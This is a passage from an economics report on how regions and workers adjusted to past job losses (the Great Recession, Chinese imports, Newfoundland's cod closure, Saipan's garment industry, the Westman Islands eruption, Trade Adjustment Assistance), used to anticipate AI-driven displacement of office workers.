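Danny Yagan's *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (2019) uses tax records to track people by where they lived before the recession, even if they later moved. For each extra percentage point that local unemployment rose between 2007 and 2009, residents were over 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015. Older people and low earners fared worst. Moving replaced little of the lost income, and Bassler and colleagues note that people who left hard-hit counties often moved only to a nearby one.

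The recovery seems faster when measured by place. Monras, in *Economic Shocks and Internal Migration*, estimates that about 60% of the initial differences between metropolitan areas could disappear within ten years. Like Foschi and colleagues, he finds that migration responds mostly through changes in arrivals. He explains this with a model in which people first decide whether to move, and then compare job prospects to choose where. A slump therefore has little effect on whether residents leave, but it leads people who were already planning to move to choose other places. A city can recover this way even if its own unemployed residents do not move.

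### The case that migration still works

Americans move between states less than they did in the 1970s, but that does not mean that they respond less to job losses. People move for many other reasons, such as marriage or the weather. Foschi and colleagues looked at the response itself, using four kinds of shock. After five years, population accounted for the following shares of the change in employment:

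| Source of the shock | Areas compared | Share due to population |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of industries | states | 61% |
| Military spending | states | 68% |
| Military spending | metropolitan areas | 9% |
| Housing wealth in the Great Recession | counties | 62% |
| Chinese imports | commuting zones | 52% |

Some of these estimates are rough. The estimate for Chinese imports has a standard error of 34 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to 100 percent. For shocks that come from a region's mix of industries, Foschi and colleagues find that the population response to a given change in jobs has stayed about the same since the late 1940s, with some ups and downs.

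In their estimates, the population response to Chinese imports kept growing, and by 2019 it accounted for over 80% of the fall in employment. Greenland, Lopresti and McHenry had also found that exposed zones lost people, but only after a long delay. They noted that these zones had been growing quickly before the shock. If one zone grew by 2% a year before the shock and 1% after it, while another grew by 1% throughout, a simple comparison of their growth after the shock would show no effect, even though the first zone's growth rate had halved.

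It is hard to decide which earlier population trend to adjust for when estimating how many people left. Autor and colleagues adjusted for population growth between 1970 and 1990 in their estimate for native-born adults aged 25 to 39, the group that did leave exposed zones. When Kovak adjusted for the group's own growth in the 1990s instead, the estimated long-run loss shrank by 32%, and with no adjustment it shrank by 47%. He thinks the results of Foschi and colleagues also depend heavily on a similar choice. Their main method assumes that each state's earlier population growth would have continued without a shock to jobs. If growth in a booming state would have slowed anyway, the method may wrongly attribute the slowdown to the shock.

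Kovak's other objection is to what the constant share means. In a simplified model, he shows that

population's share of the adjustment = η / (η + ε)

where η is how strongly population responds to wages and ε is how strongly residents' willingness to work does. If η is 2 and ε is 1, the share is two thirds. If both fall by half, it is still two thirds, although a given drop in wages now drives away only half as many people. A stable share therefore can't rule out a decline in mobility.

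The comparison by Bassler and colleagues suggests that migration depends on the type of shock. They measured several shocks each year for the same commuting zones. When demand for a zone's industries rose by one standard deviation, arrivals rose by about 5% and departures fell by about 3%. Competition from Chinese imports had no detectable effect on either after one year or five. It also had little effect on jobs in their data, so workers may have had little reason to move. That small effect is hard to reconcile with the large job losses that Autor and colleagues found, although Autor's team measured the shock over 12 years rather than year by year.

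Even Foschi and colleagues write that "Most workers remain in place, even in bad times."

### Robots and Chinese imports

Robots and Chinese imports both destroyed many American factory jobs, but Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022) found in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* that only robots led to a sizeable fall in local population, mainly because fewer people moved in. They attribute the difference to job losses outside manufacturing, which robots caused and Chinese imports did not. A nurse, for example, may still move to a town where the factory is shrinking if the hospital is hiring.

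This fits the finding that newcomers took many of the service jobs that later appeared in zones exposed to Chinese imports. It fits less well with Autor and colleagues' results for less educated zones, where employment outside manufacturing fell but the working-age population did not. If Faber and his co-authors are right, AI would reduce arrivals most where the loss of office jobs also leads to job losses in cafes, shops and other businesses that depend on office workers.

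### Displaced graduates in expensive cities

AI may displace office workers with degrees, who should find it easier to move than the factory workers of 2000 did. Many have already left home once. Population change accounted for 62% of the change in employment in the most educated fifth of counties that Foschi and colleagues studied, compared with 49% elsewhere. Many people also left the more educated zones exposed to Chinese imports.

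Housing also affects them differently. A factory worker who left a declining town for a booming city usually faced higher rents. A programmer who leaves an expensive city can pay less, and cutting rent from $3,500 a month to $1,500 saves $24,000 a year. Owners are in a worse position. If a couple put down $240,000 on a $1.2 million house and its price falls by 10%, they lose half their deposit when they sell. Some will wait for prices to recover instead.

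The main reason for doubt is that other cities with many graduates may be hit at the same time. If AI reduced the demand for paralegals, it would probably do so in New York, Chicago and Washington at once. The formula from Borusyak and colleagues shows how much this could matter. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that graduates move twice as readily as factory workers.

| Who is displaced | Shock at home | Shock in likely destinations | m | Change in population |
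|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, other places mostly spared | −6% | −1% | 0.5 | −2.5% |
| Graduates, other places mostly spared | −6% | −1% | 1.0 | −5.0% |
| Graduates, other places also hit | −6% | −5% | 1.0 | −1.0% |

In the last row, the graduates are twice as mobile as the factory workers, but their city's population falls by less than half as much. The Great Recession, which hit most of the country at once, provides weak evidence of the same pattern. Bassler and colleagues found that in places with more graduates, arrivals responded more to ordinary job growth, but not to differences in how hard the recession hit.

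Graduates could still move to cities with fewer exposed jobs, where rents are often lower, but they lose more earnings in a smaller job market than other workers do. Moretti and Yi found that the earnings gap between large and small markets was more than twice as wide for college graduates as for high school graduates. A specialist who moves to such a city may also find few jobs there that use the same skills, which Macaluso links to lower pay after a layoff. Staying in a large market would also offer less protection than usual, because its many employers would be cutting the same kind of job.

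If past shocks are a guide, the first sign of displacement in an expensive city would be fewer people moving in. Young graduates who would have moved there for a first job would stay where they studied or move back in with their parents, so some of the harm would show up in the employment figures of places with few jobs exposed to AI.

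## The closure of Newfoundland's cod fishery

Many villages on the coast of Newfoundland, a large island off eastern Canada, depended on a single industry, fishing. In July 1992 the Canadian government banned fishing for northern cod, a stock off the island's north and east coasts that had fallen to about 1% of its earlier size. By 1994 it had closed nearly all the fisheries for groundfish, the bottom-dwelling species that include cod. Officials expected the 1992 ban to last two years, but it was still in force 30 years later, according to Canadian Geographic.

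According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *cod moratorium of 1992*, the closure affected about 40,000 workers, and nearly 30,000 people lost their jobs in Newfoundland and Labrador alone. The province had roughly 450,000 adults, judging by the employment figures in Human Resources Development Canada's *Evaluation of The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS)* (1998), the main study of the aftermath. It therefore lost 6 or 7 jobs per 100 adults within about two years. The average American commuting zone lost about 1.5 jobs per 100 adults to the China shock over 18 years. Many of the cod jobs were seasonal, so the comparison overstates the loss of working time.

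### Why the villages had little other work

Hundreds of these coastal villages, which Newfoundlanders call outports, grew up where the cod fishing was good. *Above and below the water* (Hamilton, Haedrich and Duncan, 2004) explains that harsh winters, rocky soil and remoteness discouraged most other kinds of business. *Outport adaptations* (Hamilton and Butler, 2001) reports that more than 20% of the labour force on the island's Northern Peninsula worked directly in fishing in 1991. The share was 2% on the Avalon Peninsula, which has the capital, St. John's, and nearly half the population.

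The fishery also paid better than other work open to people with the same schooling. Most of the plant workers who later received federal help had belonged to a union and earned more than $10 an hour (all amounts here are in Canadian dollars), while many of the jobs left in their home areas paid close to the minimum wage. Fishing lasted only part of the year, and unemployment insurance covered much of the rest. In 1992, 156,000 people in the province received it, more than half of everyone who had worked that year.

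### The federal response

The first package, the Northern Cod Adjustment and Recovery Program, cost $484 million. It paid an income to fishers and plant workers, offered retraining, and bought back 876 groundfish licences. In May 1994, with most other stocks also closed, the government moved to a longer plan, The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS), budgeted at $1.9 billion over five years. TAGS was supposed to support workers' incomes, move many of them into other jobs, halve the industry's capacity to catch and process fish, and help the villages develop other work.

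The original budget gave slightly more to training, job projects and similar measures ($747 million) than to income support ($689 million). Clients received $211 to $382 a week, based on their earlier unemployment insurance, and in return had to take part in an activity such as a course or a community project.

This plan lasted less than a year. The government had expected about 30,000 clients, but 52,000 people applied and 40,025 qualified. In February 1995 it stopped requiring most clients to take part in training or job projects and halved the budget for them. By that autumn officials expected to spend $1.3 billion on income support and $285 million on training and job projects. In July 1996 they found that income payments alone would need another $900 million by 1999, but only $400 million was left. The government stopped funding new training and brought the end of the programme forward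 to 1998. It had confirmed to clients in writing that their payments would last longer, and some of them went to court.

The eligibility rules also rewarded people for staying put. Some fishers who had found other work when catches were poor before the closure complained that they received benefits for a shorter time than neighbours who had stayed home and qualified through government make-work projects.

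Denis Desautels, Canada's Auditor General, told MPs in October 1997 that TAGS had failed to restructure the industry or move workers out of it, and that most of the money had gone to income support (Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans, *FISH Committee Meeting*, 1997). An opposition leader at the meeting put the share at 76%. Desautels also corrected press reports that he thought income support had been a mistake. Desautels (1999) later told MPs about an audit of some $150 million in TAGS grants, which found that officials had signed more than half of the agreements after the projects had started and had monitored few of them.

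### The fleet

The government wanted to retire at least half of all groundfish licences. It held an auction in which licence holders named their price, and it accepted the lowest bids relative to the value of each boat's catch. The Auditor General of Canada's 1997 audit, *Fisheries and Oceans Canada*, found that the auction retired 478 licences for $59.7 million. Early retirement removed another 67.

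Income support made both selling a licence and retiring early less attractive. A fisher who sold a licence gave up future TAGS payments, so the government had to pay for those too, and they made up about 38% of the cost. A fisher who retired early got roughly the same money as one who stayed on income support, but lost the licence.

### How many workers found other work

Officials told the Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans that about 15,000 clients had "adjusted out" of the programme. The number depends heavily on the definition. Human Resources Development Canada, the department that ran the income support and training, published several counts in its evaluation:

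| Definition of a client who has adjusted | Clients | Share of all clients |
|---|---|---|
| Drew less than 25% of full TAGS benefits over 12 weeks (February 1997) | 14,911 | 37% |
| Had at least 80% of pre-closure income without relying more on unemployment insurance, or took a retirement option (1996) | 12,127 | 30% |
| As in the row above, but only those who retired or worked mainly outside fishing | 2,532 | 6% |
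| Met the income test and worked mainly outside fishing | 1,040 | 3% |
| Met the income test, worked mainly outside fishing and had received training, counselling or other help from the programme | 732 | 2% |

The count in the first row was 12,050 only seven weeks earlier. Fishers usually received no unemployment insurance in November, so they relied on TAGS that month and appeared less adjusted whenever the 12-week period included November.

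More clients found work outside fishing than the 3% who passed the test. In a 1996 survey, 13% of clients had their main job outside the industry, but most of them earned too little from it, or relied too much on unemployment insurance, to pass. The share with a main job outside the industry rose with schooling, from 9% of clients who had not finished high school to 18% of those who had and 28% of those with some further education. Of all clients, 72% had not finished high school.

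About 27% of clients took some training before the funding stopped. Many needed basic schooling first, and only 38% of those who took adult basic education had finished it when the evaluators surveyed them. Even clients who had trained and expected to leave fishing for good had trouble finding work. The evaluators identified about 4,850 such people, mostly plant workers, who had not yet met the income test. In 1996 only 20% of them worked outside the industry, and those who did earned about $8,000 on average. The survey came soon after the courses, so it may understate the training's eventual benefits.

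Nobody knows how these clients would have done without TAGS. They were less likely to have a job, and had lower incomes, than people of similar age and education in the same areas who claimed ordinary unemployment insurance. But the comparison group had not just lost an entire industry, so the difference is weak evidence about whether the programme helped. The department cancelled its planned analysis of the effects of training and income support when it cut the programme short. American evaluations of retraining, such as those of Trade Adjustment Assistance, have had better comparison groups.

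### Who left and who stayed

The population of Newfoundland and Labrador fell by 10% between 1991 and 2001, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Social Changes 1972-2001*. The moratorium was not the only cause. Hamilton and Butler show that the fishing regions had been shrinking since the mid-1980s, when fish were already becoming scarce. Between 1986 and 1998, the Northern Peninsula and the South Coast each lost 18% of their population. The Avalon Peninsula grew until 1992, partly because rural people moved there, and then shrank.

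Few of the people who left Newfoundland were fishery workers. About 16,000 people moved out of the province in 1995, but Human Resources Development Canada estimates that about 2,000 TAGS clients and family members left from 1994 to 1996. In its survey, 5% of clients had moved since the programme began, half of them within their own province. The programme offered money for moving, and 2% of clients took it. The evaluators attribute Newfoundland's population loss mainly to departures, whereas places in the American studies lost people mainly because fewer newcomers arrived.

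Young people made up much of the outflow. Hamilton and Butler found that 15- to 19-year-olds were the age group most likely to leave the rural regions between 1991 and 1996. Many went first to St. John's, which has the province's only university, and then left the province in their twenties. Some TAGS clients who had no plans to move encouraged their children to go. Their departure changed the villages, though evidence from Iceland's Westman Islands suggests that leaving may have been good for the children.

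Between 1986 and 1996, the number of men aged 20 to 44 fell by 11.4% on the Northern Peninsula, while it rose by 7.3% in Canada as a whole. The share of residents over 65 rose from 7.2% to 10.2% on the peninsula and from 10.7% to 12.2% nationally, so the peninsula's population was still younger than the country's but was ageing much faster. It would have aged somewhat even without the closure, because the province's fertility rate fell from 4.6 children per woman in 1966 to 1.3 in 1994.

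By 1996 unemployment in the fishing regions was 34 to 37%, about four times the national rate. Some villages kept shrinking long after the federal money ended. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Rural Depopulation* reports that Fogo's population fell from 1,030 in 1991 to 748 in 2006, and that such places often have too few year-round residents to keep schools and clinics open. Hamilton and Butler think the federal payments softened the social impact of the closure mostly by spreading it over several years.

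### Crab, shrimp and oil

The fishing industry itself recovered quickly. Cod eat shrimp and young crab, and both grew more abundant as the cod disappeared, just as foreign buyers began paying more for shellfish. By 1997 shellfish accounted for 81% of the value of all fish landed in Atlantic Canada. Hamilton and Butler judge that shellfish roughly replaced the value of the cod for Newfoundland as a whole.

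After the closure, fishing income went to fewer people and places. Anyone with a small boat could catch cod near the shore, but shrimp live further out, and catching them takes larger, more powerful boats. Crab fishing needs less investment than shrimp fishing and creates more work on land, but it also requires a licence. In 1986 the top four of Newfoundland's 16 fishing districts landed 42% of the catch by value, and by the late 1990s the top four landed more than 55%. The south of the island lost out because it had no large shellfish stocks.

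Boat owners did better than plant workers. In 1996, 40% of the fishers on TAGS met the evaluators' income test, compared with 22% of plant workers, and the evaluators thought that about 40% of the fishers may not have needed the programme. In 2022 the provincial government's *Minister Bragg Acknowledges 30th Anniversary of Cod Moratorium* put the value of the 2021 season at more than $1 billion, a near record, and the number of seafood workers at about 17,000. In the late 1980s the province had 28,000 fishers, not counting plant workers.

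Offshore oil did little for the people who lost work in the 1990s. Developers spent about $6 billion on Hibernia, an oilfield off the east coast, yet the province's total employment fell from 206,000 in 1990 to 190,000 in 1996, and net out-migration reached its highest level since Newfoundland joined Canada in 1949. The evaluation does not report how many TAGS clients worked on Hibernia, but a steady job there would normally have met the income test, and only 1,040 clients met it with any kind of work outside fishing. Others moved across the country to oil jobs in Alberta. Alberta was the most common destination for Newfoundland clients who used the programme's moving grants, and Alberta Stories' *cod moratorium* describes the oil sands there as a common choice for workers from the region.

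### What isolation explains

Two features of this case would be missing from most other closures. People hoped the cod would return, and witnesses told a House of Commons committee that the fish had always come back in 500 years of lean spells. Witnesses also described the payments as compensation for the government's mismanagement of the stock. Plant owners who wanted to keep their workers often avoided telling them that their jobs were gone, and many workers feared losing their seniority if they took another job. In 1996 about half of the TAGS clients still expected to be fishing or working in a fish plant in 2000.

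The other was seasonal unemployment insurance, which made a short fishing season pay about as well as a much longer stretch of other work. In 1996, among clients who met the income test, those who still fished had a median income of about $22,600 for roughly 12 weeks of work, while those who had left the industry had about $20,600 for 30 weeks.

The TAGS payments may also have discouraged people from moving away. About 10% of clients who qualified for less than three years of benefits moved, compared with 3% of those who qualified for more than four. However, clients with longer benefits had stronger ties to the fishery, so they might have stayed anyway.

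Hope and insurance help explain why so many workers kept their licences and skipped training. They explain less about why workers stayed on the island, since most American factory workers also stayed where they were after the China shock, even though they had much less income support and little reason to expect the factories to reopen.

Isolation accounts for more of that. The survey found that 45% of clients who had not moved were willing to leave their community for work, but 23% of all clients said a relative's job limited their plans. In the typical case, a woman who had lost her plant job was ready to train or move, but her husband was still fishing. Homeowners also feared losing what they had put into their houses, and anyone who retrained would find few jobs nearby. In Nova Scotia, a less remote province with lower unemployment, 19% of clients found work outside fishing in 1996, compared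 with 11% in Newfoundland, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Results also varied considerably between communities with similar workers, which the evaluators attributed mainly to local attitudes and how well organised each community was. Officials defending TAGS pointed to Isle Madame in Nova Scotia, where they said more than half of the clients had retrained and found other work. One new employer there, a call centre, employed 7 former clients and planned to hire 50 more. Call centres can open in remote places because they need little more than a phone line, but their work is among the most exposed to AI.

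## Small islands: Saipan, the Westman Islands and Hawaiʻi

In Newfoundland, income support and the hope that the cod would return make it hard to separate the effects of distance and small size. Saipan, in the western Pacific, lost its largest industry with no prospect of getting it back, and most of the industry's workers had to leave. On Iceland's Westman Islands, a volcano destroyed some families' houses and spared their neighbours', so economists could measure how leaving affected people. Hawaiʻi has had no comparable collapse, but economists there have explained why small, distant places keep depending on one industry and have estimated how exposed the state's jobs are to AI.

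### Saipan's garment factories

Saipan is the main island of the Northern Mariana Islands, a self-governing US commonwealth north of Guam. Its garment industry depended on legal privileges. Under a 1976 agreement with the United States, the commonwealth controlled its own immigration and minimum wage, which was still $3.05 an hour in early 2007, when the federal minimum was $5.15. Clothes sewn there also entered the United States free of the quotas and tariffs that other Asian producers faced. Factory owners could therefore bring in low-paid workers from China and the Philippines and make "Made in the USA" clothing for brands such as Gap and Levi's, as the Saipan Tribune's *From over $1 billion in sales to zero* (2009) recounts.

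Saipan's clothing industry had 34 firms in 1999. Its exports to the United States peaked at $1.08 billion in 1998 and were still $807 million in 2004, according to *Commonwealth Of The Northern Mariana Islands* (2008), a study by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The United States removed its last quotas on clothing from other countries on 1 January 2005, under a World Trade Organization agreement. This made Saipan's exemption worth much less, and firms moved to countries with lower wages, such as China, Vietnam and Cambodia. Exports fell to $317 million in 2007, six factories were left by July 2008, and the last one closed in early 2009. Congress also began raising Saipan's minimum wage in July 2007, but exports had already fallen 39% from 2004 to 2006.

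The Bureau of Economic Analysis's (2016) revised national accounts for the commonwealth show how much of the economy was lost when the factories closed. Output is in 2009 prices, and pay is not adjusted for inflation.

| Northern Mariana Islands | 2004 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output (real GDP) | $1,429 million | $795 million | −44% |
| Manufacturing output | $414 million | $18 million | −96% |
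| Hotel and amusement output | $170 million | $105 million | −38% |
| Population | 78,900 | 55,500 | −30% |
| Output per person | $18,112 | $14,324 | −21% |
| Total pay in manufacturing | $216 million | $9 million | −96% |
| Total pay in government | $217 million | $192 million | −12% |

Manufacturing accounts for about two thirds of the fall in output, based on the bureau's estimates of each industry's annual contribution. The closures indirectly caused some of the rest, but tourism also had separate problems. The number of visitors fell from 536,000 in 2004 to 389,000 in 2007.

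### The workers who had to leave

GMA News, a Philippine outlet, puts the number of foreign garment workers at 15,000, while an adviser to the commonwealth's governor told the Saipan Tribune that the industry had supported about 25,000 jobs in factories, service companies and government.

More than nine out of ten manufacturing workers were foreigners on temporary permits, according to a 2005 household survey that GAO analysed. Manufacturing employed 48% of the 22,155 temporary residents in the workforce, compared with 6% of the 14,631 US citizens and permanent residents. When a factory closed, its foreign workers lost the right to stay as well as their pay. At one firm, Kyungseung Saipan, the workers' permits were cancelled, and anyone who did not find another employer within 30 days had to report to the authorities and arrange to go home (RNZ, *113 foreign workers in Saipan left unemployed*,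 2008).

The Northern Marianas had more than 17,000 Chinese workers at the industry's peak. In 2009 the commonwealth issued 1,846 permits to Chinese nationals, according to Marianas Variety's *China closes Saipan office*.

Taken at face value, the table implies that population loss accounted for about 60% of the fall in Saipan's output within five years, which makes the island look as if it adjusted well. Foschi and colleagues found a similar share, 57%, for American commuting zones, though they measured employment instead of output. But the permit system forced many people to leave Saipan. Factory workers who went back to China also dropped out of the unemployment figures, and American statistics don't record what happened to them next.

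The population figures are also rough. They fall most steeply in 2005 and 2006, when exports were still more than half their 2004 level, and the bureau's figure for 2005 is about 5,000 higher than that year's survey found.

Residents who had never worked in a garment factory lost income mainly through cuts at the government, which employed many of them. The government had collected up to $39 million a year from a fee on goods shipped out of the islands, mostly garments, but by 2009 that revenue was almost gone. GAO's *American Samoa and Commonwealth of the Northern Mariana Islands* (2011) reports that the government partly shut down for ten days in October 2010 over a budget dispute, then cut full-time employees' hours by about a fifth, or 16 hours per two-week pay period.

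Total employment fell by 35% between 2006 and 2009, yet average earnings, adjusted for inflation, hardly changed. The departure of so many low-paid workers and the increases in the minimum wage probably explain part of this.

No industry of similar size replaced the factories. Output rose by about 28% in 2016 and 26% in 2017, when a casino opened, then fell by 20% after a typhoon in 2018, according to GAO's *Commonwealth of the Northern Mariana Islands* (2020). By 2025 tourism had shrunk by two thirds. The CNMI Office of Planning and Development's *Marianas Economic Roadmap* (2025) reports that 20% of residents were unemployed and 20% planned to leave for good. It also says that outside interests had directed both the garment and tourism industries with little regard for islanders.

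American Samoa, a US territory further south, lost one of its two tuna canneries in September 2009. The two canneries had employed about a third of the territory's workers, and total employment fell by 19% between 2008 and 2009. According to GAO, the ships that brought in the canneries' supplies and carried away canned tuna also made it cheaper to import other goods. A small island that loses its main exporter may therefore also face higher shop prices, an effect that a mainland town would hardly notice.

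### The Westman Islands eruption

Unlike Saipan's foreign workers, most displaced workers can choose whether to leave, which makes the effect of moving hard to measure. People who leave a declining place may be more ambitious or better educated than those who stay, so they might have earned more even without moving.

On 23 January 1973, a volcanic fissure opened about 300 yards from the edge of the fishing town on the Westman Islands, off Iceland's southern coast, according to *Lava Shock* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2021). All of the roughly 5,200 residents had to evacuate within hours. Lava happened to cover a third of the houses, and the people who had lived in them were much more likely to move away permanently than those whose houses survived.

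*The Gift of Moving* (Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, 2022) used this difference to estimate how leaving affected earnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the children from destroyed houses moved away, compared with 25% of the other children, and that the first group went on to earn 12% more on average. If the lava affected earnings only by making people move, the whole 12% must come from the extra 15 children in every 100 who left because of it. Those children must have gained 12% / 0.15, or 80%, on average.

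Nakamura and colleagues estimated that moving raised children's annual earnings by about 83%. The gain grew over their working lives and peaked in their prime years. The children who moved also got about 3.5 more years of schooling, while their parents ended up slightly worse off. In an earlier version of the paper, Nakamura and colleagues (2016) separated children from parents at age 25.

The 83% is very uncertain, as the paper acknowledges. One reason is that dividing by a small difference in moving rates magnifies any error. In the invented example, if the gap in average earnings were 6% instead of 12%, the gain would be 40% instead of 80%. The method also assumes that losing a house changed children's prospects only through the move, but families that lost their possessions might have made different decisions about school even if they had stayed. If schooling explained the entire gain,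 each extra year would have raised earnings by about 19%, roughly twice what economists usually find, so either something else about moving helped or the estimate is too high.

A large gain is surprising because the town's average income was, and still is, relatively high. Nakamura and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between some people's talents and their birthplace. A good skipper earns well in a fishing town, but someone who would have made an excellent lawyer earns far less there than elsewhere. Moving therefore helps the would-be lawyer much more than the skipper, even if average pay is the same in both places. The 83% estimate applies to people who moved because of the lava, so not every child on the islands would necessarily have gained as much.

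Families had been free to leave before the eruption, yet few had done so despite the large gain from moving. Nakamura and colleagues infer that children faced large barriers to moving. One likely barrier is that parents decide where a family lives and bear most of the burden of a move, while the benefit goes to their children decades later. A ten-year-old can't borrow against future earnings to compensate a father who gives up a good job on a boat. High local pay may also have hidden the gain from leaving, because a parent comparing average wages would have seen no reason to go.

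This supports the suggestion that leaving may have made Newfoundland's teenagers better off, even though the villages they left were worse off. But the young Westman Islanders moved to places that had not suffered the same shock. Their gains also came with much more education, and jobs for educated people are now more exposed to AI than work on a fishing boat.

### Why small, distant economies specialise

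The mismatch that Nakamura and colleagues describe would matter less if small islands had a wider range of jobs, but they usually don't. In *Diversifying Hawai‘i's specialized economy* (2022), Steven Bond-Smith, an economist at the University of Hawaiʻi, traces Hawaiʻi's dependence on tourism to isolation, small scale and close ties to a much larger economy.

Isolation makes it expensive to ship materials in and products out. A federal law, the Jones Act, adds to the cost by requiring ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-built and have American crews. Firms that could operate anywhere therefore tend to choose the mainland, leaving the islands with businesses that depend on something that can't move, such as the climate.

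Small scale also raises costs by spreading overheads over fewer sales. Suppose a mattress factory has overheads of $2 million a year. In Los Angeles it sells 200,000 mattresses, so overheads add $10 to the cost of each. In Honolulu it sells 10,000, so they add $200. If shipping a mattress to Hawaiʻi costs $250, the Honolulu factory can keep its local customers. If shipping falls to $100, the Los Angeles mattress is $90 cheaper and the Honolulu factory closes. Better transport can make a small place more specialised. Bond-Smith gives a similar example from 2002, when Hawaiʻi went from net exports to net imports, a change he attributes to Amazon's offer of free shipping on larger orders.

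Many industries also need suppliers, customers and skilled workers nearby, which no single firm can create alone. Firms that would come if others did therefore stay away. Bond-Smith calls this a coordination problem and thinks governments can sometimes solve it. In the late 1960s, for example, Hawaiʻi built airports, roads and housing that helped it move from plantations to tourism.

Scarce land makes adjustment harder in Hawaiʻi. About 92% of the area within 50 kilometres of Honolulu is unavailable for building because it is ocean, mountains or conservation land. Expensive floor space deters firms that need warehouses or factories, and the high cost of living has long driven residents to leave. Tourist rentals may push housing costs up further.

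Finally, close ties to the mainland give tourism in Hawaiʻi a huge market. The state received a record 10.4 million visitors in 2019, so tourism can reach an efficient size while imports meet most other needs. Before tourism, the islands specialised in sandalwood, then whaling, then plantation crops.

Bond-Smith's account surveys theory and history but does not test its explanation or show how much each factor contributes. Places other than islands also specialise; Las Vegas, for example, depends heavily on visitors. But the account fits Saipan well. The garment industry there depended on an exemption from quotas, which, unlike a beach, could disappear suddenly.

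### AI exposure in Hawaiʻi and Guam

AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or greatly speed up, and it does not predict job loss. By this measure, Hawaiʻi is less exposed than most of the country. In *Beyond the hype*, Inafuku and Bond-Smith (2026) matched the state's jobs to exposure ratings for each occupation and found that about 39,000 workers, or 7% of total employment, were in the most exposed tenth of occupations, compared with 11% nationally. At the national share, the number would be about 61,000. A US Treasury study using other data ranked the state 32nd of 50.

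The reason is tourism, because cleaning rooms, cooking and serving customers involve few tasks that a language model can do. The exposed jobs pay better, with median pay above $80,000 a year in the more exposed half of occupations and below $60,000 in the least exposed fifth. Inafuku and Bond-Smith expect AI to make many of the better-paid workers more productive without replacing them, and in January 2026 they judged its overall effect on employment limited so far.

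If AI displaced professionals such as accountants and analysts in Honolulu, Hawaiʻi would lose some of the jobs that make it less dependent on hotels. The loss would be relatively small by national standards, but these workers would have few similar employers nearby. Moretti and Yi found that college graduates lose the most from being laid off in a small job market.

Hawaiʻi could also suffer from displacement elsewhere. Exposure scores reflect a hotel receptionist's tasks but not the guests' income. If AI displaced many office workers in California, some would cancel their holidays, and Hawaiʻi would lose jobs that the scores rate as safe.

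The evidence for smaller islands is almost entirely opinion. Marianas Variety's *AI adoption grows on Guam while workforce faces new demands* reports that Roseann Jones, a dean at the University of Guam, expects automation to reduce jobs in hotels, shops and offices, with hundreds of entry-level and routine jobs at risk in the coming years. This is one economist's forecast, not a measured score. Even basic data have been scarce for the Northern Marianas and American Samoa. In 2011 GAO had to survey employers itself because the main federal surveys of jobs and wages did not cover either territory.

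### Selling work from an island

Remote work could weaken the link between distance and specialisation, because digital work doesn't have to be shipped. An islander could earn a mainland salary without moving, which would most help people whose skills have no local buyer. Someone on the Westman Islands with a talent for law or programming would no longer have to choose between family and career. Several islands have plans of this kind. After the garment factories closed, the Northern Marianas government listed call centres as a possible growth industry, and it proposed data services in its 2025 roadmap. Jones wants Guam to become a Pacific hub for remote work, though she says slow internet is a handicap.

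Bond-Smith doubts that remote work will help isolated places much. People can work from anywhere, but firms in the best-connected cities can also serve customers everywhere. New collaborations often start with chance meetings, and trust is easier to build face to face, which matters most to people early in their careers. He also warns that businesses that move easily to an island can leave just as easily.

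AI adds another problem, because the work that is easiest to sell at a distance consists of text, speech or data, which is also the work that language models do best. The highly exposed jobs that Inafuku and Bond-Smith list include tax preparers and data entry keyers, whose work an islander could do for a client thousands of miles away. Their least exposed jobs include barbers, firefighters and nursing assistants, who must work in person. If an American company replaces its remote bookkeepers with software, an island that had hoped to supply them loses the opportunity before any local job disappears. Local exposure scores would not include this loss, since they count only existing jobs.

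AI could also help small places by reducing the number of specialists they need. Jones thinks diagnostic tools could ease shortages of doctors in underserved areas, and a small firm on Guam might use AI for legal drafting or design work that it could never have hired someone to do. Mainland competitors can buy the same tools but would gain less from them, because they could already hire the specialists. The gain would be greatest in businesses with customers on the island, which for now are mostly in tourism and government.

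## Trade Adjustment Assistance and the record of retraining

Canada paid for retraining after the cod closure, then cancelled the analysis that would have shown whether the courses worked. The United States ran a similar programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), for 60 years, and economists have evaluated it several times. Members of Congress, academics and AI companies have suggested it as a model for workers who lose their jobs to AI, often without much thought about what worked, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026).

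### Who qualified and what they received

President Kennedy proposed TAA as a counterpart to lower tariffs, and Congress created it in 1962. Over the next six years officials received 26 applications and approved none. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982.

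Each application, called a petition, covered a whole workplace. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) describes the process. Three or more workers, their employer, their union or a state career centre could file within a year of the layoff. A Department of Labor investigator then judged whether the employer had cut jobs because of rising imports, because it had moved production abroad, or because it supplied or bought from a firm in that position. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone laid off from that plant over about three years qualified. Between 1974 and 2016, petitions covered about 8.2 million workers, and the department approved about 63% of the petitions.

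TAA paid for up to three years of training, typically about $7,500 a year. For people in full-time training, it also extended unemployment benefits beyond the usual 26 weeks, which typically added another $15,000 a year. It covered 90% of the cost of looking for work elsewhere and moving there, but so few people claimed this that it made up less than 0.1% of spending.

### How few workers it reached

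Chinese imports eliminated up to 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. At that rate, at most 350,000 workers would have begun training over seven years, about one for every six jobs lost, and some of them had lost their jobs to imports from other countries.

Many eligible workers never took part. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet 2012), which summarises a large federal study, reports that only about half of eligible workers received a significant benefit and roughly a quarter received TAA-funded training. Some of the others presumably found work quickly. But the rules also gave people only 8 or 16 weeks to enrol, which some local officials thought was too short to decide on a new career. Congress relaxed the deadline in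 2009, but the recession then led to long waiting lists for courses.

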